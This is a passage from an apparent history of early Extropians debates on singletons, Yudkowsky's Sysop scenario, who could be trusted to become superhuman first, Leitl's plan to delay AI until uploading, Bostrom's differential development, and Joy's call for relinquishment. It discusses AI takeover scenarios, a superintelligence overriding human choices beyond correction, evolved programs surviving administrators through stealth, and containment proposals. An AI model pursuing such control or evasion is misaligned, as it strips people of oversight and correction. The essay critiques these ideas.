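McCluskey told Bostrom that "noncoercive world government" was the right name for his idea, and that the words probably sounded odd together because it was so hard to have both. Bostrom replied that if people lived as uploads, for example, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob one another, or to forcibly stop others from forming their own communities.

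Yudkowsky's later "Sysop Scenario" extended much the same idea to the whole world. A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer. Here, a benevolent superintelligence controls matter at the lowest level, blocks any action that would harm people without their consent, and otherwise leaves everyone alone. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a recollection on a personal blog, Yudkowsky presented the idea to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001, and they objected in good humour that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The details are uncertain after so long, but subscribers made similar complaints on the lists at the time. The extropian principles, reproduced in *The Extropian Creed*, opposed authoritarian social control and favoured decentralised power.

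In late 2001 Broderick suggested calling such a being a "Custodian" or "Steward", and added that the idea was rather offensive under any name. Yudkowsky answered that these names carried over assumptions from human politics. He argued that people distrust powerful minds because the only minds they have known are human, and that a superintelligence with no desire to boss anyone around could be as impartial as a law of physics. It would take no interest in people's private lives and would stop others from interfering in them. Worley had proposed a "Unix" version in which "root", the account with unlimited power over a Unix computer, was not conscious. Yudkowsky considered this less plausible but less likely to make people think of a tribal chief. He asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether a mind or a physical rule prevented an assault.

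Unlike a physical law, the Sysop could contain a design error. If its motives were flawed, people might discover the flaw only when the Sysop acted, and nobody would then have the power to correct it. The scenario therefore depends on somebody having already worked out how to design a benevolent AI.

Leitl made a different objection in June 2002, to the enforcement more than the rules. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". He also thought a singleton would remove many choices from the world, and that permanently fixed rules would lead to stagnation. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He argued that society deters a gunman by threatening him with prison, whereas a Sysop would make the shot fail, much as a computer returns an error message. He saw no moral difference, except that the threat causes more fear and pain. He made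 the same comparison with slavery, which societies outlaw imperfectly and a Sysop could make impossible. But he called it "entirely evil" to alter people's thoughts so that they never planned the crime.

Yudkowsky chose examples in which nearly everyone supports the rule. Laws have also protected slavery, and people who helped slaves escape had to break them. Perfect enforcement of those laws would have returned every fugitive. Imperfect enforcement lets people resist a bad law before they can get it changed, so a Sysop would need the right rules from the start or a reliable way to revise them.

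He also argued that people could have fewer choices without a singleton. If several beings had unlimited control over matter, they might need extremely harsh social rules to protect themselves from one another. This is a serious reply to Leitl, but it depends on the assumption that weapons would remain much stronger than defences.

Yudkowsky described the scenario as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". In his view, the first friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed a Sysop, and its builders only had to make sure it could do the job if necessary. Leitl answered that the builders would still be deciding, because they would be creating the entity that decided. In December 2001 Yudkowsky had claimed only that the scenario was one conceivable solution to war between superhuman beings, and by June he had stopped promoting it.

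### Sandberg's conditions for dominance

Some discussions of the Singularity relied on the idea of a "dominant technology", which would give its first owner practically unlimited power over everybody else. In his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Sandberg listed four conditions such a technology would have to meet, and gave nuclear weapons as an example that did not meet all of them. The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

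| Condition | The United States, 1945 to 1949 |
|---|---|
| No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple methods such as hiding or infiltration | No: Soviet spies obtained secrets from the laboratory that designed the bomb |
| The owner is far enough ahead to prevent similar or competing technologies | No: the lead lasted about four years and did not stop the Soviet project |
| The owner can detect attempts to develop them | Too late: American aircraft picked up radioactive debris after the Soviet test |
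| The owner is clearly willing to use it to gain dominance, even if desperate groups strike back irrationally | No: the United States did not go to war to preserve its monopoly |

Sandberg thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology were also unlikely to become dominant, because any breakthrough would come amid rival groups, earlier research and early prototypes. The nuclear case supports him on how easily secrets escape, but it is a poorer guide to the other conditions. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence might itself find rivals' hidden laboratories, and its willingness to act would depend on goals that voters or allies might be unable to influence.

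Sandberg also asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists in more fields, so a group can hardly get far ahead in all of them without hiring too many people to stay small. He guessed that the minimum lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This is good evidence against a lone inventor with a secret workshop, but weaker evidence against a project that can copy its AI and train each copy in a different field, because computing power would then limit the project more than the supply of experts would.

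### Nielsen's dominant and limited AI

Nielsen, who had called the dominant AI hypothesis highly questionable, described an alternative "Limited AI" that would leave people in charge of some parts of life. He argued that great intelligence need not bring the wish or the ability to rule, and gave the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Machines might prefer a niche that humans hardly use and have little reason to compete with them for resources. Humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition. People might use such an AI as they use the *Penicillium* fungus, although he allowed that the fungus may be using them.

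Nielsen's example of bacteria is only partly reassuring. People ignore most bacteria but sterilise whatever they want clean. A machine that began in its own niche could likewise expand into places that people need. Nielsen was right that dominance does not follow from intelligence alone, but his examples do not show how likely a machine is to stay limited.

His distinction also differs from Bostrom's. Bostrom imagined a machine singleton that people would hardly notice because it only enforced background conditions such as security. Like a Limited AI, it would let people run their own affairs, but it could overrule them. A Limited AI might be too weak to stop a rival.

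### Proposals to keep power dispersed

Chislenko's ideal was a "free-market Society of Mind", in which many minds with different goals would coordinate without coercion. He contrasted it with a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the collective mind in *Star Trek*. He was working on a model of such a system, the Hypereconomy, in which independent agents would trade information about how valuable things were in different situations. Other agents would coordinate them and decide who owned which knowledge. He wanted more research on contracts, secure communication and game theory so that these systems would be ready in time.

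A market of this kind needs some way to restrain an agent strong enough to ignore its contracts. If the other agents combine against it, they must stay stronger than any single member and agree on when to act. A coalition that always managed this would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, although no single mind would control it.

Max More thought that ordinary economic activity would keep power dispersed. He thought superintelligence would most probably come from closer integration of people and machines, and so would spread quickly. An advanced superintelligence would then exist among billions of augmented humans and companies that used software to link their employees' minds. It would need their money and cooperation, as he had argued when he predicted a "Surge". His argument is much weaker if the first superintelligence is a separate machine that its owners do not share.

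Brin relied on openness. He argued, as he had in his book *The Transparent Society*, that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another accountable, which requires information to flow freely. He thought that a civilisation with massive technology but no matching accountability could not last. He also disliked the idea of humanity merging into a being that thinks one thought at a time. In his novel *Earth*, people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness. He was also writing a sequel to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels in which cautious robots prevent a human Singularity for thousands of years because they fear it would hurt people, as a Sysop with too broad an idea of harm might also do.

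Openness relies partly on surveillance, which Bostrom listed among the technologies that could help a singleton form. For Brin's purposes, ordinary people and the powerful must be able to watch each other. Ordinary people must also understand what they see and be able to act on it, and they might be unable to do either when watching a superintelligence.

### What each side had to assume about speed

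A lead matters more when progress is faster. Suppose two projects improve at the same exponential rate and one is six months ahead. If their systems double in ability every two years, the leader's is only about 19% better. If they double every month, it is 64 times better, and if they double every week, about 67 million times better. One project can take control through its lead alone only if the takeoff is short compared with the time its rivals need to catch up.

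Bostrom gave a reason to expect such speed even if nobody could write software more intelligent than a human. In his "nanotech-uploading argument", he reasoned that nanotechnology would let people upload minds and build computers to run them very fast. Drexler had sketched a computer the size of a sugar cube with about a million times the processing power of a human brain. An upload running a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Yudkowsky disagreed with More and argued that a "human-equivalent" AI would already be well beyond human, because it would combine every human ability with the advantages of a machine.

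The case for dispersed power depended on technology spreading faster than the leader could improve it. Sandberg gave the example of the mobile phone. In the 1980s almost only the rich owned one, and Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 a sizeable part of the population had one. He thought new technologies were spreading ever faster, but said this had to be compared with how quickly newer ones appeared. Software can spread much faster than phones if its owner releases it, but hardly at all if the owner keeps it secret.

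Slow progress could still lead to a singleton, because countries could form one by agreement. It might also upset the balance of power. In an August 1997 exchange on defences against grey goo, one participant argued that even if nanotechnology matured slowly, each partial success would greatly benefit the power that achieved it. If those benefits helped that power reach the next success first, a small lead could grow over many years. Fast progress could produce several superintelligences if rival projects took off together.

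### Who could be trusted to go first

On 25 March 1999 the Extropians argued about what to do if only one person or group could become superhuman first. Den Otter considered any "Power" other than himself an unacceptable threat, because nobody could predict it and everyone else would be at its mercy. He would rather have no Singularity than live under "posthuman Gods", and thought libertarians and anarchists had to agree.

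Lorrey replied that under this rule nobody would ever upload, since somebody had to be first. He proposed screening candidates with lie detectors and voice-stress analysers, then having them take something like an oath of office. Den Otter expected this to catch only bad liars and openly unstable people. Others could trick the tests or bribe the investigators, and the rich and powerful would have no reason to submit to them. Even a kind person might become murderous after enhancement. Den Otter suggested instead that a small group sign a contract, pool its money and skills, and transcend at the same moment. But the members would still have to trust one another not to start early, and the contract would do nothing for anyone outside the group.

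Yudkowsky thought den Otter's attitude would make everyone sabotage everyone else. If only one human could become a Power, the average person's chance was one in six billion, and he put den Otter's at no more than one in a hundred. A selfish person would therefore do better to help build an AI quickly and hope that it was friendly. By that estimate of den Otter's chances, the AI is the better choice if it has more than a 1% chance of arriving in time and being friendly. But den Otter could also choose to prevent any Singularity and live an ordinary life. Yudkowsky could rule that out only because he thought there was almost no chance of a future with neither a nanotechnological disaster nor a Power.

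When asked whom he trusted, Yudkowsky chose Elisson, his planned AI, over any human, including himself. He argued that he could read an AI's source code, while den Otter trusted his own mind without knowing how it worked. But Elisson did not yet exist, and reading a program does not reveal everything it will do after rewriting itself. If an organisation had to choose a human, Yudkowsky expected it to prefer an altruist such as Lee Daniel Crocker, another subscriber.

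Crocker said he would not trust himself in their place. He said he was an altruist because he needed other people's cooperation, and his attitude would probably change if he stopped needing it. He was "more committed to rationality than to humanity", even if a superintelligent version of him concluded that some people's atoms had a better use. Lorrey, who quoted this answer, then proposed giving the first uploads hard-wired restrictions similar to Asimov's laws until perhaps 10,000 people had uploaded and could limit what any one of them did. That might restrain uploads from attacking one another, but it would give much less protection to the billions who had not uploaded if the 10,000 agreed among themselves.

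Yudkowsky doubted that people would keep their promises after becoming superintelligent. Humans evolved a sense of honour because they make mistakes, have different goals and can hurt one another. He had ruled out ever using humanity for spare atoms because a fallible mind that saw a reason to do so was more likely to be wrong than right. That justification would no longer apply to a superintelligence, so even a sincere oath might lapse once the person who swore it had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

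How long the choice of the first mind would matter depended on whether all advanced minds would reach the same conclusions. If they would, the choice mattered only in the early stages, when, Yudkowsky feared, a partly enhanced person might run amok. Otherwise, it might matter forever. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, in March 2000, Yudkowsky described an artificial mind that would offer den Otter an upload but still leave him at the mercy of a Power other than himself.

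## The proposal to enhance humans first and hold AI back

Den Otter had wanted to hold AI back until he could upload himself. Leitl also wanted human enhancement to come before AI, but for everyone's sake. In spring 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) had called for people to give up the most dangerous research. Leitl thought Joy was right about the danger, but wrote that September that relinquishment would not work, "at least not sustainably", and that speeding up some technologies while inhibiting others might save humanity. He wanted only a pause, and in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in April 2001, he asked people to "hold the horses until we're ready".

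Yudkowsky also thought that the order of technologies could decide whether people survived, but he wanted Friendly AI first.

### Why Leitl expected AI to come too early

Broderick asked Leitl what being "ready" meant. On 1 May 2001 Leitl replied that people had to become less vulnerable, and explained why he feared that AI would arrive before they did:

1. Hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software, so more and more of the world's computing power goes to waste.
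2. Molecular circuits and fast optical networks will widen the gap, until a network the size of a planet is running bloated and faulty programs.
3. Somebody will find a way to breed programs by Darwinian selection that use the network far better, and will release one deliberately or by accident.
4. People will quickly lose control, and may die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism".
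5. Uploads will take longer. The brain has no tidy design that engineers can summarise, so they will have to imitate it neuron by neuron.

The argument depends most on its third step. Finney had argued that self-improvement could not take off until people built a superhuman intelligence themselves, and that their slow progress so far showed how hard this was. Leitl answered that nobody needs to understand intelligence in order to breed it. He called co-evolution, in which competing organisms drive one another's development, "dirt stupid" and pointed out that it still produced humans. But it took billions of years. The sudden takeover Leitl described would require an evolutionary search to succeed quickly on the computers available, and he did not estimate how long one would take.

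In October 2000 Leitl did describe how he would attempt it, proposing networks of simple units whose wiring, growth and even rules of mutation would all evolve. He admired the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve circuits to control a small robot, but thought de Garis's hardware was puny. He would have preferred about a thousand signal-processing chips with roughly a gigabyte of memory between them, and he expected a superintelligence to need far more.

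Leitl also thought that docility and power were "mutually exclusive" in such an AI, because competition makes its behaviour unpredictable. Goertzel expected AIs on the internet to develop while serving people, and worried more about evil humans using them. Leitl worried more about the AIs themselves, because system administrators would hunt any program that spread by itself and switch off the machines it ran on, leaving only programs that were stealthy, cunning and economical.

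This is a good argument against releasing self-copying programs, but it does not apply to every AI. Leitl accepted that the Singularity Institute was not a considerable threat, since it had few resources and said it would not use evolutionary methods. He was more afraid of military research, de Garis and renegade authors of computer worms. He also warned the Institute that programs that rewrite programs might bring in evolution "via the back door".

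Finney listed four conditions for Leitl's catastrophe. Evolution would have to produce an AI, and the AI would have to improve itself without hitting a bottleneck, want to wipe out humans, and succeed. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the total risk would be about 6%. At 80% each, it would be about 41%. Finney's third condition is too strict, because an AI could kill people as a side effect. Leitl's argument also didn't require the catastrophe to be close to certain, since he thought any non-negligible chance of human extinction made the attempt a terrible idea.

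When Sandberg complained that Leitl was hiding difficult steps behind shorthand, Leitl cheerfully asked how else he was supposed to "weasel" himself "out of half-baked arguments".

### What people would do during the pause

By March 2002 Leitl had turned the proposal into a list. He was not against AI as such, he wrote, and thought it inevitable in the long run. He objected to building it while large numbers of slow biological humans lived together on one planet. His measures included:

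- keeping experiments with evolved AI on computers with no outside connection, and wiping the machines before anyone reuses them;
- building no AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog;
- tracking AI researchers and the sale of computer clusters;
- paying hackers to find weaknesses in the internet, and giving it hardware that could isolate or shut down infected parts;
- speeding up research on brain scanning, neural simulation and self-copying industry in space.

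Leitl proposed that once uploading worked, a small first group of uploads would act as regulators while as many other people as possible uploaded too. Then the restrictions would end. He admitted that he disliked half of these measures.

When Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, asked what readiness would look like, Leitl said between a million and a billion uploads, preferably away from Earth. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2002, so even a billion uploads would leave out roughly five in six. Leitl hoped to bring along as many as he could, but he expected the change to kill most of those who stayed behind.

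In a May 2001 post, Leitl wondered whether to respect the wishes of people who refused to be uploaded, or to upload them anyway and let them decide after a day or two whether to end their new lives. The second option would protect them only by overriding their decision, which an extropian audience was unlikely to accept.

### Who would hold AI back, and for how long

Leitl's first answer to the problem of enforcement was that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked how Leitl could be so sure that he knew better than the people who had built the AI and worked hard to make it friendly. Leitl replied that a mistake on his side would kill some researchers, while a mistake on theirs could kill everyone on Earth and on many other planets.

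Yudkowsky thought this ignored the danger of waiting. If the AI would have been safe, destroying it might leave Earth unprotected against grey goo. He also argued that if one planet could wipe out its neighbours, some other civilisation would probably have done it to Earth already. Leitl said he would treat credible developers of grey goo in the same way. That answers the grey goo objection, but it would require him to find and stop dangerous work in two fields instead of one, anywhere in the world.

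He soon wanted something milder, writing on 3 October that heavy enforcement would quickly do more harm than good because it would provoke rebellion. He hoped researchers would regulate themselves, and wanted no rules at all while AI remained far below the dangerous level. He aimed only to reduce the number of "potential apocalyptic nuclei" while humanity passed through what he called the tight spot, not to stop every project. As a hypothetical example of how this could lower the risk, if 100 projects each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. With 20 such projects it would be 18%. This assumes that the remaining projects are no more dangerous than the ones that stopped, but Yudkowsky expected bans to drive the work into secret projects run by rogue groups, which would make each remaining project more dangerous.

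Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, called Leitl's idea "temporary relinquishment" and thought it would never happen. He saw no sign of "Turing Police", the agency that restrains AIs in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and thought there were at most twenty years left to create one. He asked whether the government was going to watch every line of code every hacker typed, when everyone might soon have strong encryption. He also thought governments would never ban software that had become a huge market.

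Finney disagreed about both the timeline and the politics. He thought superhuman AI might take longer than twenty years because chips could stop improving, software had always improved slowly, and AI researchers had a record of optimism. He expected the public to notice gradual progress and thought that, if frightened, they might demand restrictions. He stressed that he was predicting this, not recommending it. Under restrictions, he argued, hackers working in secret would face a task far harder than any open-source project, for a distant and uncertain reward. Only the few people ideologically committed to AI would continue, and their progress would be slow.

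Finney had the better argument about hackers, but Atkins identified a more serious obstacle. AI has since become an enormous business, and no government has outlawed attempts to make it more general.

James Rogers rejected Turing Police as useless and wrong in principle, but he worried that developers were careless. He wrote that most seemed to plan on flipping a switch and watching the universe change, when they should prepare for failure as an army would. He wanted hard limits on an AI's resources until safeguards existed, and thought a limited AI could still earn enough to help move people off the planet. This plan needs no worldwide authority, but developers would have to accept a handicap. Rogers himself thought governments might enter an arms race, each expanding its AI as fast as it could while still hoping to control it.

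Leitl compared his proposal with the rules on genetic engineering, a field that continues to advance even though governments regulate recombinant DNA research and severely restrict work on dangerous pathogens. Clemmensen argued that computing might be harder to supervise because there were too many computer scientists to watch, and any large bureaucracy that tried could become corrupt. Any office building or computer shop already had enough machines to build a cluster. Repairing the world's insecure software would take years, and Leitl's dangerous period would have begun by then.

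### Research that helps uploads also helps AI

Leitl himself worked on molecular circuitry, the hardware he expected to make evolved AI possible. Yudkowsky asked, "Didn't you just say those labs should be nuked?" Leitl answered that nobody could run uploads without such circuits. He compared the circuits to recombinant DNA, which can help to cure leukaemia or to make a weapon, and said that building an AI before uploads existed would be the irresponsible use.

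Leitl explained why he wanted the hardware, but he did not address the problem that better computers would bring AI closer as well as uploading. Uploading research would also advance neuroscience, and he had himself recommended that AI researchers borrow ideas from that field.

The first step of his argument also counts against a long pause. If hardware improves faster than software, unused capacity grows during the pause. If computing power doubled every two years, a twenty-year pause would leave about a thousand times as much of it for an escaped AI to use. The pause would make a sudden takeover worse unless people were much better protected by the end of it.

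### Whether uploads would be safer

Leitl imagined an exodus in which nearly everyone who wanted to upload did so before anyone could enhance themselves without limit. Finney did not see why this would be safe. If one upload improved itself faster than all the others and became almost infinitely powerful, the rest would be at its mercy, along with the computers they ran on. He asked whether Leitl thought a race was fairer if many people started together, or thought a crowd would hold back the leader. He also suspected that most people would refuse to upload because the idea repelled them, or would be unable to afford it.

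Leitl thought early uploads would be much less dangerous than AIs, mainly because of their "limited initial kinetics". They would be slow and use a great deal of power, while an AI that had evolved on the same hardware might run many orders of magnitude faster. Over time people would find better ways to encode themselves, until nobody could tell them from AIs and the threat disappeared. He admitted in May 2001 that the plan was "iffy", because the first uploads might grow impatient and leave everyone else to die.

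Hanson had studied uploads more closely in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he assumed that AI would prove so hard that engineers could copy a brain before they could design a mind. Leitl thought AI was easier than uploading, so he needed somebody to restrain it, whereas in Hanson's scenario the difficulty of AI held it back. The magazine *Extropy* first published the paper, and Kurzweil's website republished it in June 2001.

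Hanson calculated that with Drexler's mechanical nanocomputers, an upload could live in a body 7 millimetres tall, use about 16 watts, and move and think about 260 times as fast as a person. Leitl's slow uploads are therefore likely only if uploading arrives when computers are barely good enough for it, and a delay would make that timing less likely.

### Cheap copies and falling wages

Hanson thought the most important fact about uploads was that people could copy them. A copy needs no childhood or training, so the population could grow as fast as factories built computers. He gave the example of a contract lawyer who would agree to be copied as long as the copy's life was worth living. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, running a copy costs $10,000, and she would accept life on another $5,000. Investors could profit by lending money for new copies until the wage fell to about $15,000.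 A few uploads like her would be enough to lower the wage this far, even if every other lawyer refused, and most contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person.

Total wealth would still rise. Hanson argued that people who owned shares or land, or who had lent money to uploads, could become richer without working, but those who had only their labour to sell would lose out. He preferred to tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and to give the money to the people who lost out. He also wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people, because he thought groups rarely revolt against a society in which they have friends and property.

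He expected copying to change what uploads valued. The population would come to consist of people who were willing to work for little, valued life even when it was hard, and saw the end of one copy as a minor loss. This weakens a main attraction of putting uploads first. Leitl distrusted AI because evolution would shape its goals, and that concern also applies to uploads, although their goals would start out human.

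Hanson opposed delay. He argued that if politicians held uploading back, computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the change would be more sudden when it came, and the first few uploads could take more of the available jobs. He thought delay might make the arrival of machines that assemble things atom by atom less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have time to catch up.

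### Amplification as a gentler route

People could also become more capable without uploading. Vinge had recommended intelligence amplification in 1993, though he could not show that it was safer than AI. In March 2002, Samantha Atkins told Leitl that she wanted more work on human augmentation, links between people and computers, and medical nanotechnology. She doubted that minds shaped by a physical world would stay healthy as uploads, or that uploading would raise intelligence fast enough if people put AI largely on hold.

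Leitl answered that augmentation still meant wearable computers, and that the implants she had in mind would need medical nanotechnology, which engineers could develop only after simpler kinds. He thought they agreed on most of the early goals, and he expected wearable devices to develop from mobile phones.

Samantha Atkins argued in October 2000 that people should get used to AI by working with it. Software assistants that helped them with things they cared about would reduce their fear, and trust could grow as the programs became more general. She thought building a superintelligence in a basement and releasing it without warning would provoke the worst reaction.

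Amplification requires no ban and offers benefits at every stage, so it is much easier to start than Leitl's programme. But it does not hold AI back, because AI researchers can use the same tools. It improves the odds of a good outcome only if it makes people wiser about AI faster than it helps them build AI.

### Bostrom's general principle

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom gave the name "differential technological development" to the idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence when it arrived. For example, he thought defences against nanotechnological weapons should come before many countries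 had the weapons.

Leitl had proposed the same thing in one sentence in September 2000, but Bostrom applied it differently. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help people with other risks, and they would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless reaching it through uploading was important. He also favoured intelligence amplification, since it could help against many kinds of threat.

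Under this principle, the best order depends on how risky each technology is and how much it would reduce the risk from the other. As an invented example, suppose that AI carries a 40% risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 30% risk. If a successful AI would cut the later risk from nanotechnology to 5%, the total risk is 43% with AI first and 58% with nanotechnology first. But if nanotechnology made uploads possible, and uploads cut the risk from AI to 15%, the total with nanotechnology first falls to about 40%. Leitl and Yudkowsky could therefore accept the same principle and recommend opposite orders.

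The main objection is that nobody may be able to control the order in which the technologies arrive. Competitors gain by developing whatever pays best, and progress on one technology can help another. Bostrom's principle can still apply if people have some influence over funding and research, because it calls for a change in timing rather than a permanent ban. But the change must be large enough to reverse the order. In 2000, Yudkowsky's estimates put AI twenty years ahead of uploading. On those estimates, delaying AI by five years and bringing uploading forward by five would still have left AI ten years ahead. By October 2026, AI was in wide commercial use, and nobody had uploaded a human brain.

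## Giving up or regulating dangerous research

Leitl wanted a temporary delay, and Bostrom wanted to change the order in which technologies are developed. Bill Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. His career made it hard to call him an enemy of technology. He had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems, was its chief scientist and had developed an influential version of the Unix operating system.

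In autumn 1998 Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar, and Kurzweil gave him part of a book he was about to publish. The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski described people letting machines make more and more of their decisions, until society became so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He doubted that nanotechnology would work any time soon, until a physicist told him in summer 1999 that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy then expected that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

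### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single engineered bacterium, nanomachine or robot could become many. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years. Runaway copying there could at worst disable machines or a network, but he thought it could do far more harm in the physical world.

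This premise fits AI less well than it fits engineered diseases or grey goo. Good and Vinge expected machines to outthink people, and one such machine could be dangerous without copying itself. Joy said little about that possibility. He worried about the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself, so rules based on his reasoning might cover robot factories but not a seed AI.

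Joy next argued that individuals would be able to use these technologies, because knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes. Companies were doing most of the research on the new technologies, and they could not profit from publicising its dangers. The premise that knowledge would be enough has proved only partly right for AI. The most capable systems have needed expensive hardware to train, although copying a trained system takes much less.

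Joy's third premise was that no defence would work in time. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, an immune system for the living world that would attack dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could stop the shield from attacking the living world itself, as in an autoimmune disease. He also rejected escape into space, because most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow those who left. This premise is the least supported part of his case. He gave a reason to fear one shield, then claimed that defences against engineered diseases and robots would have side effects at least as dangerous as the original threats. Vaccines and sanitation defend against disease without such side effects.

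Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He wanted inspections of laboratories and online activity, new protection for companies' secrets, and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. Scientists would also have to report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it. He did not say exactly which research should stop.

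His second premise makes this conclusion harder to act on. If a few people with the right knowledge can cause a catastrophe, inspectors have to find every such group. Joy accepted that this would require verification "on an unprecedented scale" and that people who valued their privacy would strongly resist it. He thought the danger justified the verification, and cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more.

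### The list and the Stanford symposium

The April issue of *Wired*, with Joy's essay, was on sale by 13 March 2000. That day Smith (2000), in *The Future Doesn't Need Us*, recommended the essay to the Extropians list as thoughtful, well informed and "quite anti-extropian". Smith had earlier praised Burkhead's attack on free manufacturing, and now predicted that an overwhelming majority of people would share Joy's attitude once the issues became better known.

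A few hours later another subscriber replied that "the end of humanity" could mean two things. It could mean that everyone was killed, for example by grey goo or a plague, which extropians would oppose. It could also mean that people changed greatly, perhaps even into non-biological beings, which most extropians accepted. Moravec went further and regarded robots as humanity's children, who could succeed us no more tragically than biological children succeed their parents. The subscriber suspected that people who objected were obeying a survival instinct and needed a better argument. But parents do not normally expect their children to kill them, and someone can welcome successors while objecting to being killed by them.

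Others worried about the political consequences. Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, feared that the essay would become a "marketing slick" for people who wanted more state control.

On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec spoke, as did the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza. An attendee whose report appears in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* estimated the audience at 700 to 800. Merkle argued that researchers had to develop nanotechnology before people with a different view of the world did. Joy asked him whether it was mainly an offensive or a defensive technology, and the attendee thought Merkle avoided the question. Kurzweil read out a mock press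 release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software, but near the end he conceded that completely unrestrained research was probably naive.

Mike Linksvayer, who reported on the event to the Extropians list, thought Merkle was right but irritating, and noted that he had barely addressed Joy's points. Linksvayer considered many of Joy's concerns valid but found him an authoritarian scaremonger. He also complained that Joy gave hardly any details of relinquishment beyond pointing to arms-control treaties.

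The panel's most substantial answer is in the transcript of a talk, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, evidently by Moravec. He compared the new technologies to dynamite, which in a sense already reproduces itself, because anybody can learn from a book how to make it. Society suffers occasional bombings and has developed ways to limit them, much as animals evolved immune systems after the first parasites. If somebody released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had created it. He put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero" because they need no special materials and people can develop them on a small scale, which is also why Joy feared them.

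Moravec's point about enforcement is strong, but the immune system is a poor comparison for a single disaster that could kill everyone, because immune systems evolved through animals that survived infection and passed on their resistance. Moravec accepted that "considerable damage" might come before the response, but Joy's concern was that nobody might be left to respond.

Joy had a better reception outside the movement. Wired's July issue printed responses from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to the Extropians list, expressed disappointment that most were favourable, because its writer had expected readers to criticise Joy as harshly as the list had. The post predicted that every group that hoped to coerce others would start to call its demands "relinquishment". In February 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and only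 his remedies were unworkable.

### More's reply

Max More published his answer to Joy on 7 May as the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The Extropy Institute (2000) announced it in a press release eleven days later. More criticised Joy for ignoring years of work by people who had thought about these dangers, then argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical. He also wrongly claimed that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's prediction that people would gradually merge with machines. Joy did discuss it, and thought that people who took this path would probably lose their humanity.

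On practical grounds, More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them cures, wealth and military power. They had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those weapons are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. He thought rules that only careful people obeyed would be worse than none, because they would leave the most powerful technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster while also working on defences. For AI, he recommended that people absorb each advance into their businesses and bodies, so that humans and machines never became opposing sides.

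That advice works only if defences can keep up with attacks, and Joy's third premise is that they cannot. Max More listed defences he wanted, such as methods of disabling engineered germs, but did not show that they would succeed. If Joy was right that attackers have a lasting advantage, faster research in open societies would give them more weapons without making them much safer. Their enemies would also learn from the research, because open societies publish most of what they learn.

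In the ethical half of his essay, More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite possible loss outweighs any finite sacrifice. Relinquishment would be the obvious choice if it greatly reduced the risk of extinction and did little harm. He thought it met neither condition, because worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance of success and even the attempt would delay treatments for billions of sick people. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that people overlook because it happens to one person at a time.

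The comparison shows how much harm a delay could do, and Yudkowsky had used the death rate in a similar way. But when one person dies, others can keep looking for a cure, whereas extinction would leave nobody to look and no later generations would be born.

More then claimed that relinquishment might be wrong even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he valued the free search for knowledge and the drive to surpass human limits more than survival. Nobody can refute this as a statement of his own values, but it does not justify exposing other people to the risk. He had argued that Joy could never get six billion people to agree to stop the research, but nobody had asked for their agreement to continue it either.

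### Kurzweil and fine-grained relinquishment

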